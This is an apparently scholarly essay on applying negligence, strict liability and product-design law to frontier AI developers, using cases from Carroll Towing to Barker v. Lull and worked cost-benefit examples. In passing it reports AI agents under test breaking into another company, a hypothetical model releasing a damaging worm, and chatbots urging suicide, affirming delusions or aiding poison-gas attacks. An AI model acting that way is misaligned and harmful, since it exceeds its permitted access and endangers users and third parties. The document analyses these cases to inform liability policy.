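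The men from the tug had been careless. The harder question was whether Conners Marine, the barge's owner, had been careless too, because then it would have to bear part of its own loss. Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees, found no general rule, and explained why there couldn't be one: the danger changes with the place and the weather. An owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the injury it will do if it does (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable if

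*B < P × L*.

The burden included the bargee's confinement as well as his wages. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison" and that he must go ashore at times. But this was wartime, the January days were short, and crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry. The court held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. It left open whether one had to be there at night.

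### Counting only the harm a precaution avoids

The Second Circuit reduced Conners's recovery only for harm that a bargee on board could have prevented, although the formula, read literally, compares the burden of a precaution with all the harm a loose barge might do. The barges would have broken away even with the bargee aboard, because the men from the tug would have ignored his protests, so Conners recovered in full for the damage from the collision. It had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking, which the bargee could have prevented by going below, finding the hole and calling for help.

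Whether the law requires a precaution can depend on whether its cost is compared with the total expected loss or only with the part it would prevent. Suppose a barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking loose on a given day, and that the collision would do $5,000 of damage and the sinking another $8,000. The expected loss is $13 a day, but a bargee who can prevent only the sinking reduces that by $8. If his day's work costs $10, the owner has no duty to employ him, even though $10 is less than $13.

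Shavell's model leads to the same rule, because the total cost to society keeps falling as long as an extra dollar of care removes more than a dollar of expected harm. For one precaution that cuts the probability of harm from *P₀* to *P₁*, the test becomes

*B < (P₀ − P₁) × L*.

Negligence is easier to apply to general-purpose AI than one might expect, because the claimant picks a particular precaution, such as another month of testing, and argues that it was worth its cost. The jury does not have to list everything the model can do or decide whether it is safe in general. However, like the test in *Edwards*, the formula sets no ceiling on residual risk.

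The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted a looser version of Hand's formula in section 3 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, an influential summary of American law. Under section 3, a person is negligent if they do not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. These are Hand's three variables, but section 3 does not require a calculation. Jury instructions usually include even less of the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is a way to think about that decision, but few juries calculate it.

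### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose a developer could delay a model's release for more safety work, at a cost of $20 million. The model might cause a loss of $50 billion, and the delay would cut the chance of that by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. The delay then avoids

*0.0005 × $50 billion = $25 million*

of expected harm, so the company owes it. If the delay cuts the chance by only a tenth as much, it avoids $2.5 million, and the company may release the model at once. These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real. The answer flips at 1 in 2,500, and it is hard to see what experiment could distinguish that from 1 in 20,000. A rule of gross disproportion, as in *Edwards*, would be less sensitive. With a factor of 10, the company would owe the delay even on the lower estimate.

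A jury could average the estimates. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the optimists are right and the delay cuts the risk by 0.005 points, and a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it cuts the risk by 0.5 points. The average cut is about 0.055 points, worth about $27 million, so the company should wait. Most of that average comes from the pessimists' estimate, even though it is probably wrong, because it is a hundred times larger. Averaging is sensible, but the jury must still decide how much weight each camp deserves, and the expert witnesses will disagree about that too.

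Suppose that a $1 million test would reveal which camp is right. The company could then delay only if the pessimists were right, and society would be about $15 million better off on average than if the company always delayed. By Hand's reasoning, the company has a duty to run the test even if nobody can yet say whether it has a duty to delay. So when the probability is unknown, developers still have one fairly clear duty under negligence law, which is to find out what they can.

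### Risks a careful person may ignore

English courts weigh similar factors, but they have held that some foreseeable risks are too small to require precautions. In the leading case, *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords found that a cricket club was not negligent when a ball hit Bessie Stone outside her house in Manchester. The batsman had hit the ball almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch. Players had hit balls into the road about six times in 38 years, and the club knew it could happen again. Lord Porter wrote that a remote possibility of injury is not enough for negligence. There must be "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it", or nobody could safely drive a car.

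*Carroll Towing* still matters. Goudie (2020), in *Liability for Accident in Public Park*, reports that the High Court considered the case when it found that a London council had no duty to warn people on a park path about a cricket match next to it. The court had to consider how serious an accident might be, how likely it was, and what anyone could have done to prevent it.

An AI developer could not rely much on *Bolton* if the possible harm were enormous. In 1966 the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Australia, considered a ship that had spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. It found the ship's engineer careless even though a fire was very unlikely, because he could easily have stopped the leak and had no good reason to let it continue. Scale also matters. If a company ran 10,000 grounds like the one in Manchester, about 1,600 balls a year would land in the road, and the risk of injury would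 no longer be remote.

### Whether an industry can set its own standard

Hand had dealt with industry custom fifteen years before Carroll Towing. In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts of rising winds, and four other tows on the same route had taken shelter. The masters of the Hooper and the Montrose heard nothing because their private radios were out of order. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, but in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the tugs liable. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and "courts must in the end say what is required". A radio cost little, worked reasonably well, and gave a tug warnings it could get no other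 way.

Hand added that there was no real custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not. He thought a court could then at least say that the careful owners were right and the others too slack. This may be the more useful part of the decision for AI, where practices differ from company to company. A developer that omits a safeguard its competitor uses will struggle to call the omission industry practice, though it can still argue that the safeguard is useless or costs too much.

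Voluntary standards therefore influence the required level of care but don't determine it, and they are stronger evidence against a developer that ignores them than for one that follows them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, describes compliance with good AI standards as persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but not automatic proof.

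The early AI standards may be too vague to show whether a company took reasonable care. Choi's example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It lists principles such as safety, privacy and fairness but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". Without set thresholds, a jury can hardly tell whether a company met the standard.

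Choi suggests treating AI developers more like doctors and lawyers, whom courts judge by the established customs of their profession. A doctor who follows a minority school of medicine is not negligent just because most doctors disagree with it. This rule would leave room for different approaches while methods are changing, and it would require experts to testify about what the custom is. Courts could still condemn practices that are obviously unacceptable.

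Deferring to industry custom seems a poor fit for frontier AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If they all cut their testing to beat one another to market, the shorter tests would become the custom. Courts have occasionally found even doctors negligent when they followed their profession's custom. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for failing to give a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the profession did not routinely test people that young.

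Developers' promises may matter more than industry custom. Many developers have told governments that they will guard against dangerous behaviour by their models, and governments may have held back from regulating partly for that reason. Ramakrishnan argues that these companies should not now be able to deny a duty to take such care. But holding them to their promises would give later companies a reason to promise less.

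### Verdicts that come years later

A common complaint about negligence is that nobody learns what reasonable care required until long after the event. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first, so courts produce few precedents. A jury might judge a model released in 2026 after developers have replaced it many times. Jurors are supposed to consider only what the company knew or should have known at the time. But they also know that the disaster happened, which makes it hard to believe that its probability beforehand was only 1 in 10,000.

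The delay is a serious problem if developers use negligence to decide what is safe enough to release today, but less so if negligence is a backstop. As van der Merwe and colleagues argue, a court can consider new technology case by case without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and the threat of a long lawsuit can change a company's behaviour well before any verdict.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

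Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence, despite its faults, suits general-purpose models better than the stricter alternatives. One reason is that the duty of care doesn't depend on a sale, so it can cover a developer that lets thieves steal its weights, publishes them recklessly, or uses a dangerous model only internally. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised that whoever holds anthrax must guard against someone stealing it to kill people. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model that, during testing, wrote a computer worm that escaped and damaged machines around the world. Two years later, OpenAI agents under test broke into the company Hugging Face.

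Negligence mainly protects people's bodies and property, so a developer may owe no duty under existing doctrine if an AI sales agent defrauds a customer or a chatbot's sexual messages traumatise a child. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. New York's highest court took a comparable step in 2023, when it let a claim proceed against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded an outsider.

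Ramakrishnan's other main reason is that negligence can account for benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A thousand answers are worth $1,000 to the public and bring the company $10, but a few people misuse the information, at an expected cost of $50. Society gains from the answers, but under strict liability the company would lose $40 and would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it would pay nothing if answering was reasonable.

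Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, would deal with this by subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help. The company would take the money and still train the model to refuse, because each answer would still expose it to a loss. The subsidy would have to reward useful answers about medicine in particular, and about thousands of other subjects, which no government is likely to manage. This reply is convincing for everyday questions, but less so for abilities that few people need for legitimate work, since the public loses little if the model refuses.

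### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Someone harmed by a chatbot rarely knows how the company tested it. Expert witnesses may also be scarce, because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes letting the jury infer that the developer was careless from the model's behaviour alone when the model plainly malfunctions, such as by urging a user to commit suicide or endorsing a psychotic user's delusions. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), negligence law already allows this inference for accidents that ordinarily happen because someone was careless. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care, much as a British employer must prove that it did everything reasonably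 practicable.

Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, as conduct that violates clear expectations of safety, or as conduct that contradicts the developer's own intentions for the model. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not count. Frank answers to a user who had truthfully said he was a lawyer researching suicide cases probably would not count either, even if he later killed himself.

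This is one of the more promising ideas for open-ended systems, because a court can tell that urging a teenager to die is not one of a chatbot's uses even without a complete list of them. The rule does much less about misuse, since a model that finds a security hole for a criminal posing as the software's owner has done nothing visibly wrong.

A large number of users also weakens the inference from harm to carelessness. Suppose a careful developer's model fails badly in one conversation in 100 million, and a careless developer's in one in a million. At a billion conversations a day each, the careful developer's model will fail ten times a day and the careless developer's a thousand times. Both developers will end up in court, so a single serious failure is weak evidence of carelessness. The failure rate is much better evidence, and the developer has the logs needed to measure it, which is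 a good argument for the stronger version of the rule.

### Weil's case for strict liability

American law imposes strict liability on a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, though courts rarely add to the list.

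Ramakrishnan sees further obstacles to applying the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to AI. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so gun makers are not liable under it. The Third Restatement also excludes any activity in common use, so AI development could become harder to classify as abnormally dangerous because more companies were doing it. It is also difficult to say which abilities would count. Even if conducting a cyberattack is abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether finding flaws in sophisticated code is too. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could decide only by weighing risks against benefits, which courts do openly in negligence cases.

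According to Ramakrishnan, Weil's central argument is that negligence does not cover the danger that remains after a developer has taken all the precautions it can. A model may do something harmful that current science could neither predict nor prevent. The jury then cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and the victim bears the loss.

Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model can be careless in itself. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid made a similar point in *Bolton v Stone*, saying that if a club cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. Choi considers unpredictability a weak excuse, because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls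 can foresee the general kind of harm, if not the details. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

Ramakrishnan seems to be right about the law, but this answer makes the Hand formula harder to apply. A jury can decide whether one more month of testing was worth $20 million. To decide whether a company should have released a general-purpose model at all, it must weigh all the model's benefits against all its possible harms. Judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide such questions.

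### Proving that the precaution would have worked

Weil also argues that causation may be very hard to prove, because nobody can fully trace how a model produced its output. A claimant in negligence must show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, the claimant must prove that the test would have exposed the fault and that the developer would have acted on it.

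The problem would remain even if we knew the probabilities exactly. Suppose the developer that should have spent $20 million on a delay faced a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, which the delay would have reduced to 0.15%. Reasonable care required the delay, since it would have avoided $25 million of expected harm. But if the catastrophe happens, there is only a one in four chance that the delay would have prevented it, so the victims lose on the usual standard of "more likely than not". In general, omitting a precaution is probably the cause of the harm only if the precaution would have removed more than half the risk, so a company could skip one that removes a quarter of the risk and never pay damages for it.

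Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a company failed to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. In 1962 a court awarded full damages against a ship whose captain had not tried to rescue a missing sailor, even though the sailor had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was gone.

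These cases show that Weil's problem need not defeat a negligence claim, but they leave victims dependent on a sympathetic judge. Under strict liability, victims would not have to identify a missing precaution, but they would still have to prove that the model had caused the harm, which can be difficult. For example, a victim may never find out that the hacker who stole their bank login used AI.

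### Harm that no company could pay for

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. If a company would lose everything in either a $1 trillion disaster or a $5 trillion one, strict liability gives it no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. Negligence gives it a reason to take care, because doing so could let it escape liability altogether.

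In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company worth $5 billion can choose between three safety programmes for a model that might do $200 billion of harm. The last two columns of the table follow from the other figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Expected loss to the company if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
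| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the company adds its safety costs to its expected loss and picks the basic programme, at a total of $60 million, although society would be far better off with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan believes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the better programmes, but the numbers only partly support this. A jury that applied the Hand formula would require the comprehensive programme, because moving up from the advanced one costs $150 million and avoids $800 million of expected harm. The company would still choose the basic programme, because risking a lawsuit with it costs $60 million and satisfying the jury costs $200 million. If it expected the jury to accept the advanced programme, it would adopt that for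 $50 million. In this example, negligence improves on strict liability only if the jury requires less care than the formula does.

### Reasons not to look for danger

If reasonable care requires developers to run tests, as the $1 million example suggests, the worst effect of liability may be to discourage testing. A company's own research can help claimants show that it knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A jury could find a company careless for not testing, but the victims would then have to show what the tests would have found.

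Liability can also distort how a company releases a model. A developer's logs may record a criminal using a closed model in a cyberattack, but there may be no record if the criminal uses a copy of an open model. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to release the model openly, even though that is riskier. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse, because under negligence, choosing a riskier release without good reason at least counts against the developer.

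Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a company that did not look for harm, did not disclose it, or did not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, they could make directors personally liable for some of these failures. They could also penalise a developer for omitting a safeguard that a comparable developer used, which would write Hand's remark about the slack tug owners into statute.

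Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 those capabilities were emerging, and Ramakrishnan wanted the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks and to empower independent parties to check that work before anyone is hurt.

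## Barker v. Lull Engineering and weighing a design's risks against its benefits

In a negligence case, the jury judges how a company behaved. American product liability law lets an injured person argue instead that the product itself was defective, and the manufacturer can lose even if it took reasonable care. Courts therefore need a way to tell a defective design from one that is merely dangerous, since a car or a kitchen knife can hurt people however well it is designed. The Supreme Court of California gave a leading answer in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978).

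In August 1970 Ray Barker was working on a building site at the University of California at Santa Cruz. The regular operator of the site's high-lift loader, a large machine with forks like a forklift's, had called in sick. He later testified that the ground was too steep for the lifts planned that day, that the job needed a crane, and that he was frightened. Barker, who had used the loader only a few times, took his place. As he raised a load of timber towards the second storey, his workmates thought the loader was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of timber hit and seriously injured him.

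Barker's experts pointed out that the loader had no outriggers (arms that extend to the ground to steady a machine), roll bar, seat belts, or "park" position. The manufacturer's experts answered each point, testifying that the loader did not need outriggers on the kind of ground it suited, that it was too bulky to roll completely over, and that a seat belt would stop an operator from getting out quickly.

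The jury voted ten to two for the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment. The trial judge had told jurors that a defective design is one "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". Jurors might have taken this to excuse any danger that an ordinary buyer would expect. They might also have ignored the risk to an inexperienced operator, whose use of the loader was foreseeable even if nobody intended it.

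The court replaced that instruction with two tests, and a design that fails either is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, the product must perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the benefits of the design must outweigh its risks. The court treated consumer expectations as a minimum standard because consumers often have no idea how safe a product could be. They may also expect a danger that the manufacturer could easily have removed. In 1972 the same court had held that a lawnmower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though anyone could see it.

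### What jurors weigh and who must prove it

California's standard jury instruction on the risk-utility test, number 1204, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, lists five factors:

- the gravity of the potential harm from using the product;
- the likelihood that this harm would occur;
- the feasibility of a safer alternative design at the time of manufacture;
- the cost of an alternative design;
- the disadvantages of an alternative design.

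The judge can add other factors to the list. The list resembles the Hand formula, but it divides the burden of a precaution into its cost and its disadvantages. The main difference is the burden of proof. The injured person must prove that the defendant made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The manufacturer must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh the risks.

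The Supreme Court of California put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so the manufacturer loses if the jurors cannot decide whether a design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court gave two reasons. First, the evidence about which other designs were feasible, and what they would have cost, is technical, and the manufacturer has most of it. Second, the court had created strict product liability partly to spare victims the difficulty of proving negligence, and they would face the same difficulty if they had to prove that a design's risks outweighed its benefits.

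Jurors also judge the design in hindsight. A manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose if the design turns out to be unsafe, which would matter for AI models because people discover some of their abilities only after release. New Jersey's supreme court went further in a 1982 asbestos case, holding manufacturers liable for hazards that nobody could have known about at the time. New Jersey Courts' *Products Liability* (2020), a short official history, records that people thought the decision went too far. A developer in California could probably still argue that no filter against an unknown ability was feasible when it released the model, but it would have to persuade the jury that the ability was unknown.

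### The requirement of a reasonable alternative design

In 1998 the American Law Institute published a rule that is harder on victims than California's, in section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, a design is defective under this section if "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and if leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant must prove both. Ray Barker would have needed to show that a loader with outriggers was feasible and would have prevented his accident, while under California's rule he only had to show that the existing design caused his injury.

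A design is also not defective merely because a better one exists. New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions based largely on section 2(b), notes that several versions of a product may all be reasonably safe. A New Jersey appeals court later applied similar reasoning to a 2016 Honda CR-V that had no system to warn drivers drifting out of their lane. Such systems were available, but the court held that the lack of one did not make the design defective, because the car steered properly without it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would not have to adopt every safeguard that a competitor offers.

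The alternative-design requirement angered some law professors. Bradley's *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2014) quotes Frank Vandall's complaint that the requirement "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law", and Patrick Lavelle's charge that its drafters were aligned with special interest groups. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the rule, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They argue that most American courts already required an alternative in design cases, and that the requirement fits widely shared views about the purpose of liability.

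Henderson and Twerski have a point, because it is hard to call a design bad without comparing it with something. But an injured person has to pay experts to make the comparison. For an AI model, those experts would also need access to the model, which the defendant controls.

### A swimming pool with no safer version

In *Barker*, the court left open whether a product can be defective when no safer design is feasible. The Supreme Court of New Jersey took up that question in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983). Gary O'Brien went uninvited to a house and dived into an above-ground pool. The water was about three and a half feet deep, and the outside wall was marked "DO NOT DIVE" in half-inch letters. His outstretched hands slid apart on the wet vinyl lining, and his head hit the bottom.

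One of O'Brien's experts testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the latex used in in-ground pools, but admitted that he knew of no above-ground pool lined with anything but vinyl. The manufacturer's expert argued that the slipperiness could make a pool safer, because in a shallow dive the diver's hands would glide along the bottom and keep the head from striking it.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that O'Brien did not have to prove that a safer design existed. A jury could decide that the risks of such pools outweighed their usefulness even if nobody could make the bottom any other way. The court distinguished essentials from luxuries. If a product meets a critical need and can be designed in only one way, people may have to accept its dangers. But some products are so dangerous and of so little use that the manufacturer should pay for the harm, even if the cost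 drives them off the market. The majority also worried that otherwise, no matter how many people a product killed, its manufacturer could avoid liability with a warning label.

Justice Sidney Schreiber agreed that O'Brien deserved a new trial, because there was evidence that a deeper pattern on the vinyl would have made it less slippery. But he did not think a jury should judge a whole type of product. O'Brien had offered no evidence of how many families enjoyed these pools, how many accidents happened in them, or what insurance would cost. One jury's verdict would not bind the next, so the same pool could be defective in one case and acceptable in another. Schreiber thought a judge could condemn a type of product, and gave the example of a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets.

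New Jersey's legislature restricted this kind of liability in 1987. Under the statute, as reproduced in 2026 in Counsel Stack's *New Jersey Statutes*, a manufacturer is not liable for a design if no practical and feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. New Jersey Courts describe a narrow exception for products that a judge finds, by clear and convincing evidence, to be egregiously unsafe and of little or no use. The judge must also find either that ordinary users cannot be expected to know of the product's risks or that it threatens serious injury to other people.

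A general-purpose AI model would almost never fall within that exception, however dangerous one of its abilities was, because it is useful for so many other things. How the product is classified matters a great deal, because the same weights could provide both a plainly useful chatbot and a service that designs nerve agents for anonymous customers. If the developer can remove the dangerous ability and keep the rest, a safer alternative design exists, and the court does not have to condemn the whole type of product. If the developer cannot, the court has to weigh everything the model does.

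So the design test may offer little protection against the most dangerous models. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with a very useful model that nobody knows how to safeguard against catastrophic misuse. The developer gives access to a customer who is obviously not competent to use it safely. A claim about the model's design would probably fail, because the model has great value and there was no better design. The developer's mistake was giving that customer access, and a victim would have to sue for negligence over that.

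### A stricter filter for chemistry questions

The risk-utility test is more practical when someone can point to a specific safeguard. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas from household products, follows its answer and injures his neighbour. The neighbour sues the developer and proposes an alternative design with a stricter refusal filter, which is software that blocks questions or answers it classifies as dangerous. The figures in this example are invented, but they show what a jury would have to count.

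We can apply the five factors in turn, using hypothetical numbers. For gravity, the average attack does $10 million of harm. For likelihood, the chatbot receives 200 million legitimate chemistry questions a year, and another 2,000 from people who want to hurt someone. The existing filter misses 20% of those dangerous questions, and the stricter one would miss 5%. One dangerous answer in 100 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

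The stricter filter was feasible, because the developer had already built it before deciding not to use it. It would cost another $2 million a year to run. Its main disadvantage is that it would refuse one legitimate question in 100, while the existing filter refuses one in 1,000. An answer is worth $5 on average to the person who asked. Some refusals also lead to injuries, for example when someone asks which cleaning products they must not mix. Suppose that one refusal in 100,000 leads to an accident that an answer would have prevented, and that each accident costs $500,000.

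| Yearly effect | Existing filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions answered | 400 | 100 |
| Harm from attacks | $40 million | $10 million |
| Legitimate questions refused | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Value of the lost answers | $1 million | $10 million |
| Harm from accidents after refusals | $1 million | $10 million |
| Extra running cost | none | $2 million |
| Total | $42 million | $32 million |

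The stricter filter saves $10 million a year overall, so the neighbour has a good case. But it withholds 1.8 million useful answers from users, and the result depends heavily on what those are worth. If the average answer is worth $11, the existing filter is slightly better. The existing filter is also better if most attackers could have found the recipe in a library, so that only one dangerous answer in 200 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

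It would be very hard to measure how often an answer makes that difference. If the jury cannot choose between one in 100 and one in 200, the developer loses under *Barker* and the neighbour loses under section 2(b). For AI, the burden of proof may decide more cases than the list of factors does.

Under *Barker*, jurors consider an alternative's adverse consequences for the consumer, so the answers users lose clearly count. This avoids a problem with HSE's checklist for inspectors, under which a British firm leaves out costs to the public. New Jersey's version of the test also counts a product's usefulness "to the public as a whole", which would include people who never use the chatbot but benefit from the work of chemists who do.

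Jurors who read instruction 1204 literally could reach the opposite verdict. They might compare the benefits of the existing design, 200 million answers worth about $1 billion, with the $40 million of harm from attacks, and conclude that the design is fine. By that reasoning, the developer would not need a filter at all, because even if all 2,000 dangerous questions got answers, the attacks would do $200 million of harm, far less than $1 billion.

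The law professor David Owen, whom New Jersey Courts quote, avoids this mistake with what he calls a "micro-balance", in which jurors decide only whether the manufacturer was right to leave out a particular feature. The Second Circuit made much the same correction in *Carroll Towing* when it counted only the harm that a bargee on board could have prevented. Some rule of this kind is essential for a product as useful as a general-purpose model, because its total benefits are large enough to outweigh the harm from almost any design flaw.

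The neighbour faces another obstacle because he was not the chatbot's customer. In 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser company after someone turned its fertiliser into a weapon. The court reasoned that the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan fears that this focus on the customer can also affect the weighing of risks and benefits. For example, training an open model to refuse to help cause a pandemic would inconvenience biologists who use it, but most of the people protected would not be users.

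### Whether a trained model has a design

A refusal filter looks like part of a product's design, because people decided what it should block. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can be part of the design too. If those instructions made the model's responses too agreeable, and one endorsed a psychotic user's delusions, a jury could sensibly ask whether different instructions would have been better.

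But most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, which Ramakrishnan describes as "discovered rather than designed". An algorithm found them by trial and error. If the system prompt had no flaws but the weights contained a dangerous tendency that nobody noticed, the victim's real complaint is that the developer did too little testing. In Ramakrishnan's view, asking a jury about the cost of an "alternative design" is then a confusing way to ask how much testing the developer should have done, a question juries address directly under negligence law.

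Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. If a developer's software flags a suspicious account and employees fail to review it, no change to the model would have helped. If the developer monitors accounts with a separate model that it never sells, a court might have to decide whether that second model is part of the product. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be undesirable for liability to depend on such technical details.

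Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, is more optimistic about product law. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, Sharkey argues that a claimant could rely on any choice developers make, including how they set up training, clean the data and test the model. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* similarly finds human choices at every step of AI development. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2023) adds that courts already examine technical design choices in product and copyright cases, and could do the same for machine learning. Ramakrishnan concedes Sharkey's point about these choices, but thinks product law will sometimes lead jurors to misjudge how much the choices matter.

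I would put the point about design in Sharkey's favour.

Developers choose a model's training data at least as deliberately as engineers choose the width of a loader's base. Ramakrishnan's point about testing is stronger, because a test improves safety only if the developer acts on the result. A claimant who complains that the developer did not run a test must still show what the developer would have changed, and the changed model is the alternative design.

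How hard this is to prove depends on the change. If the alternative is a filter, an expert can add it to the same model, submit the attacker's question a thousand times and count the refusals. That is easier than rebuilding a loader and repeating an accident. If the alternative is to leave material out of the training data, the expert may have to train a second model, which few victims could afford. The second model might also differ from the first in ways unrelated to the missing material.

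An AI filter's failure can be hard to classify as a design defect or a manufacturing defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a crack in it does, and American law then holds the manufacturer liable without weighing risks and benefits. Mark Geistfeld, the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, points out a difficulty with this distinction in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. Engineers design an airbag to inflate under specific physical conditions, so an airbag can work as intended and still fail to save someone. But the goal of an AI safeguard is often the safe result itself, such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful answer that gets through departs from what the developer intended, however good the filter is.

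Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" because developers would be automatically liable when safeguards that reduce harm failed. He would instead ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. Another solution is to treat a filter's measured error rate as part of its design. The jury in the chemistry case would then decide whether a 20% miss rate was acceptable, given what it would cost to reach 5%.

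Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that treating all AI as a product, with liability for defective design, would be unworkable more often than not. They would use negligence for some applications and product liability or strict liability for others. Choosing a rule by application is harder with a general-purpose model, because one set of weights may serve many applications.

### Fixing one use and harming another

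A general-purpose model has benefits and risks in thousands of unrelated uses, and a jury has to decide which to count. A sensible rule is to count only the uses that the proposed alternative would change. A chemistry filter should not affect the model's help with contracts, so the jury can ignore contracts. If the proposal is to remove chemistry from the training data, the jury must also consider the nurses, cooks and firefighters who rely on the model's knowledge of chemistry. If the claimant argues that the developer should never have released the model, the jury must count every use.

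The injured person can therefore reduce what has to be weighed by proposing a narrow change. The developer will reply that the change has wider effects, and sometimes the developer will be right. Courts faced this problem before AI. The Supreme Court of California discussed a car whose fuel tank exploded in a crash. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but made other, more common accidents worse. In *Lewis v. American Cyanamid Company*, a New Jersey case about an insecticide fogger, the injured man's expert proposed a propellant that was three times less flammable. The manufacturer's expert replied that it could cause birth defects, damaged the ozone layer and was under too much pressure to use safely in a fogger.

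Under New Jersey's model instructions, an alternative design must make the product safer overall, so one that would have prevented the claimant's injury does not qualify if it would have caused more injuries elsewhere. Engineers can list most of the situations that matter for a loader, but nobody can list them all for a general-purpose model, and training it to refuse one kind of question may change how it answers others. A developer can compare the old and new versions on a large sample of past conversations, which would reveal the common side effects but could easily miss the rare and serious ones.

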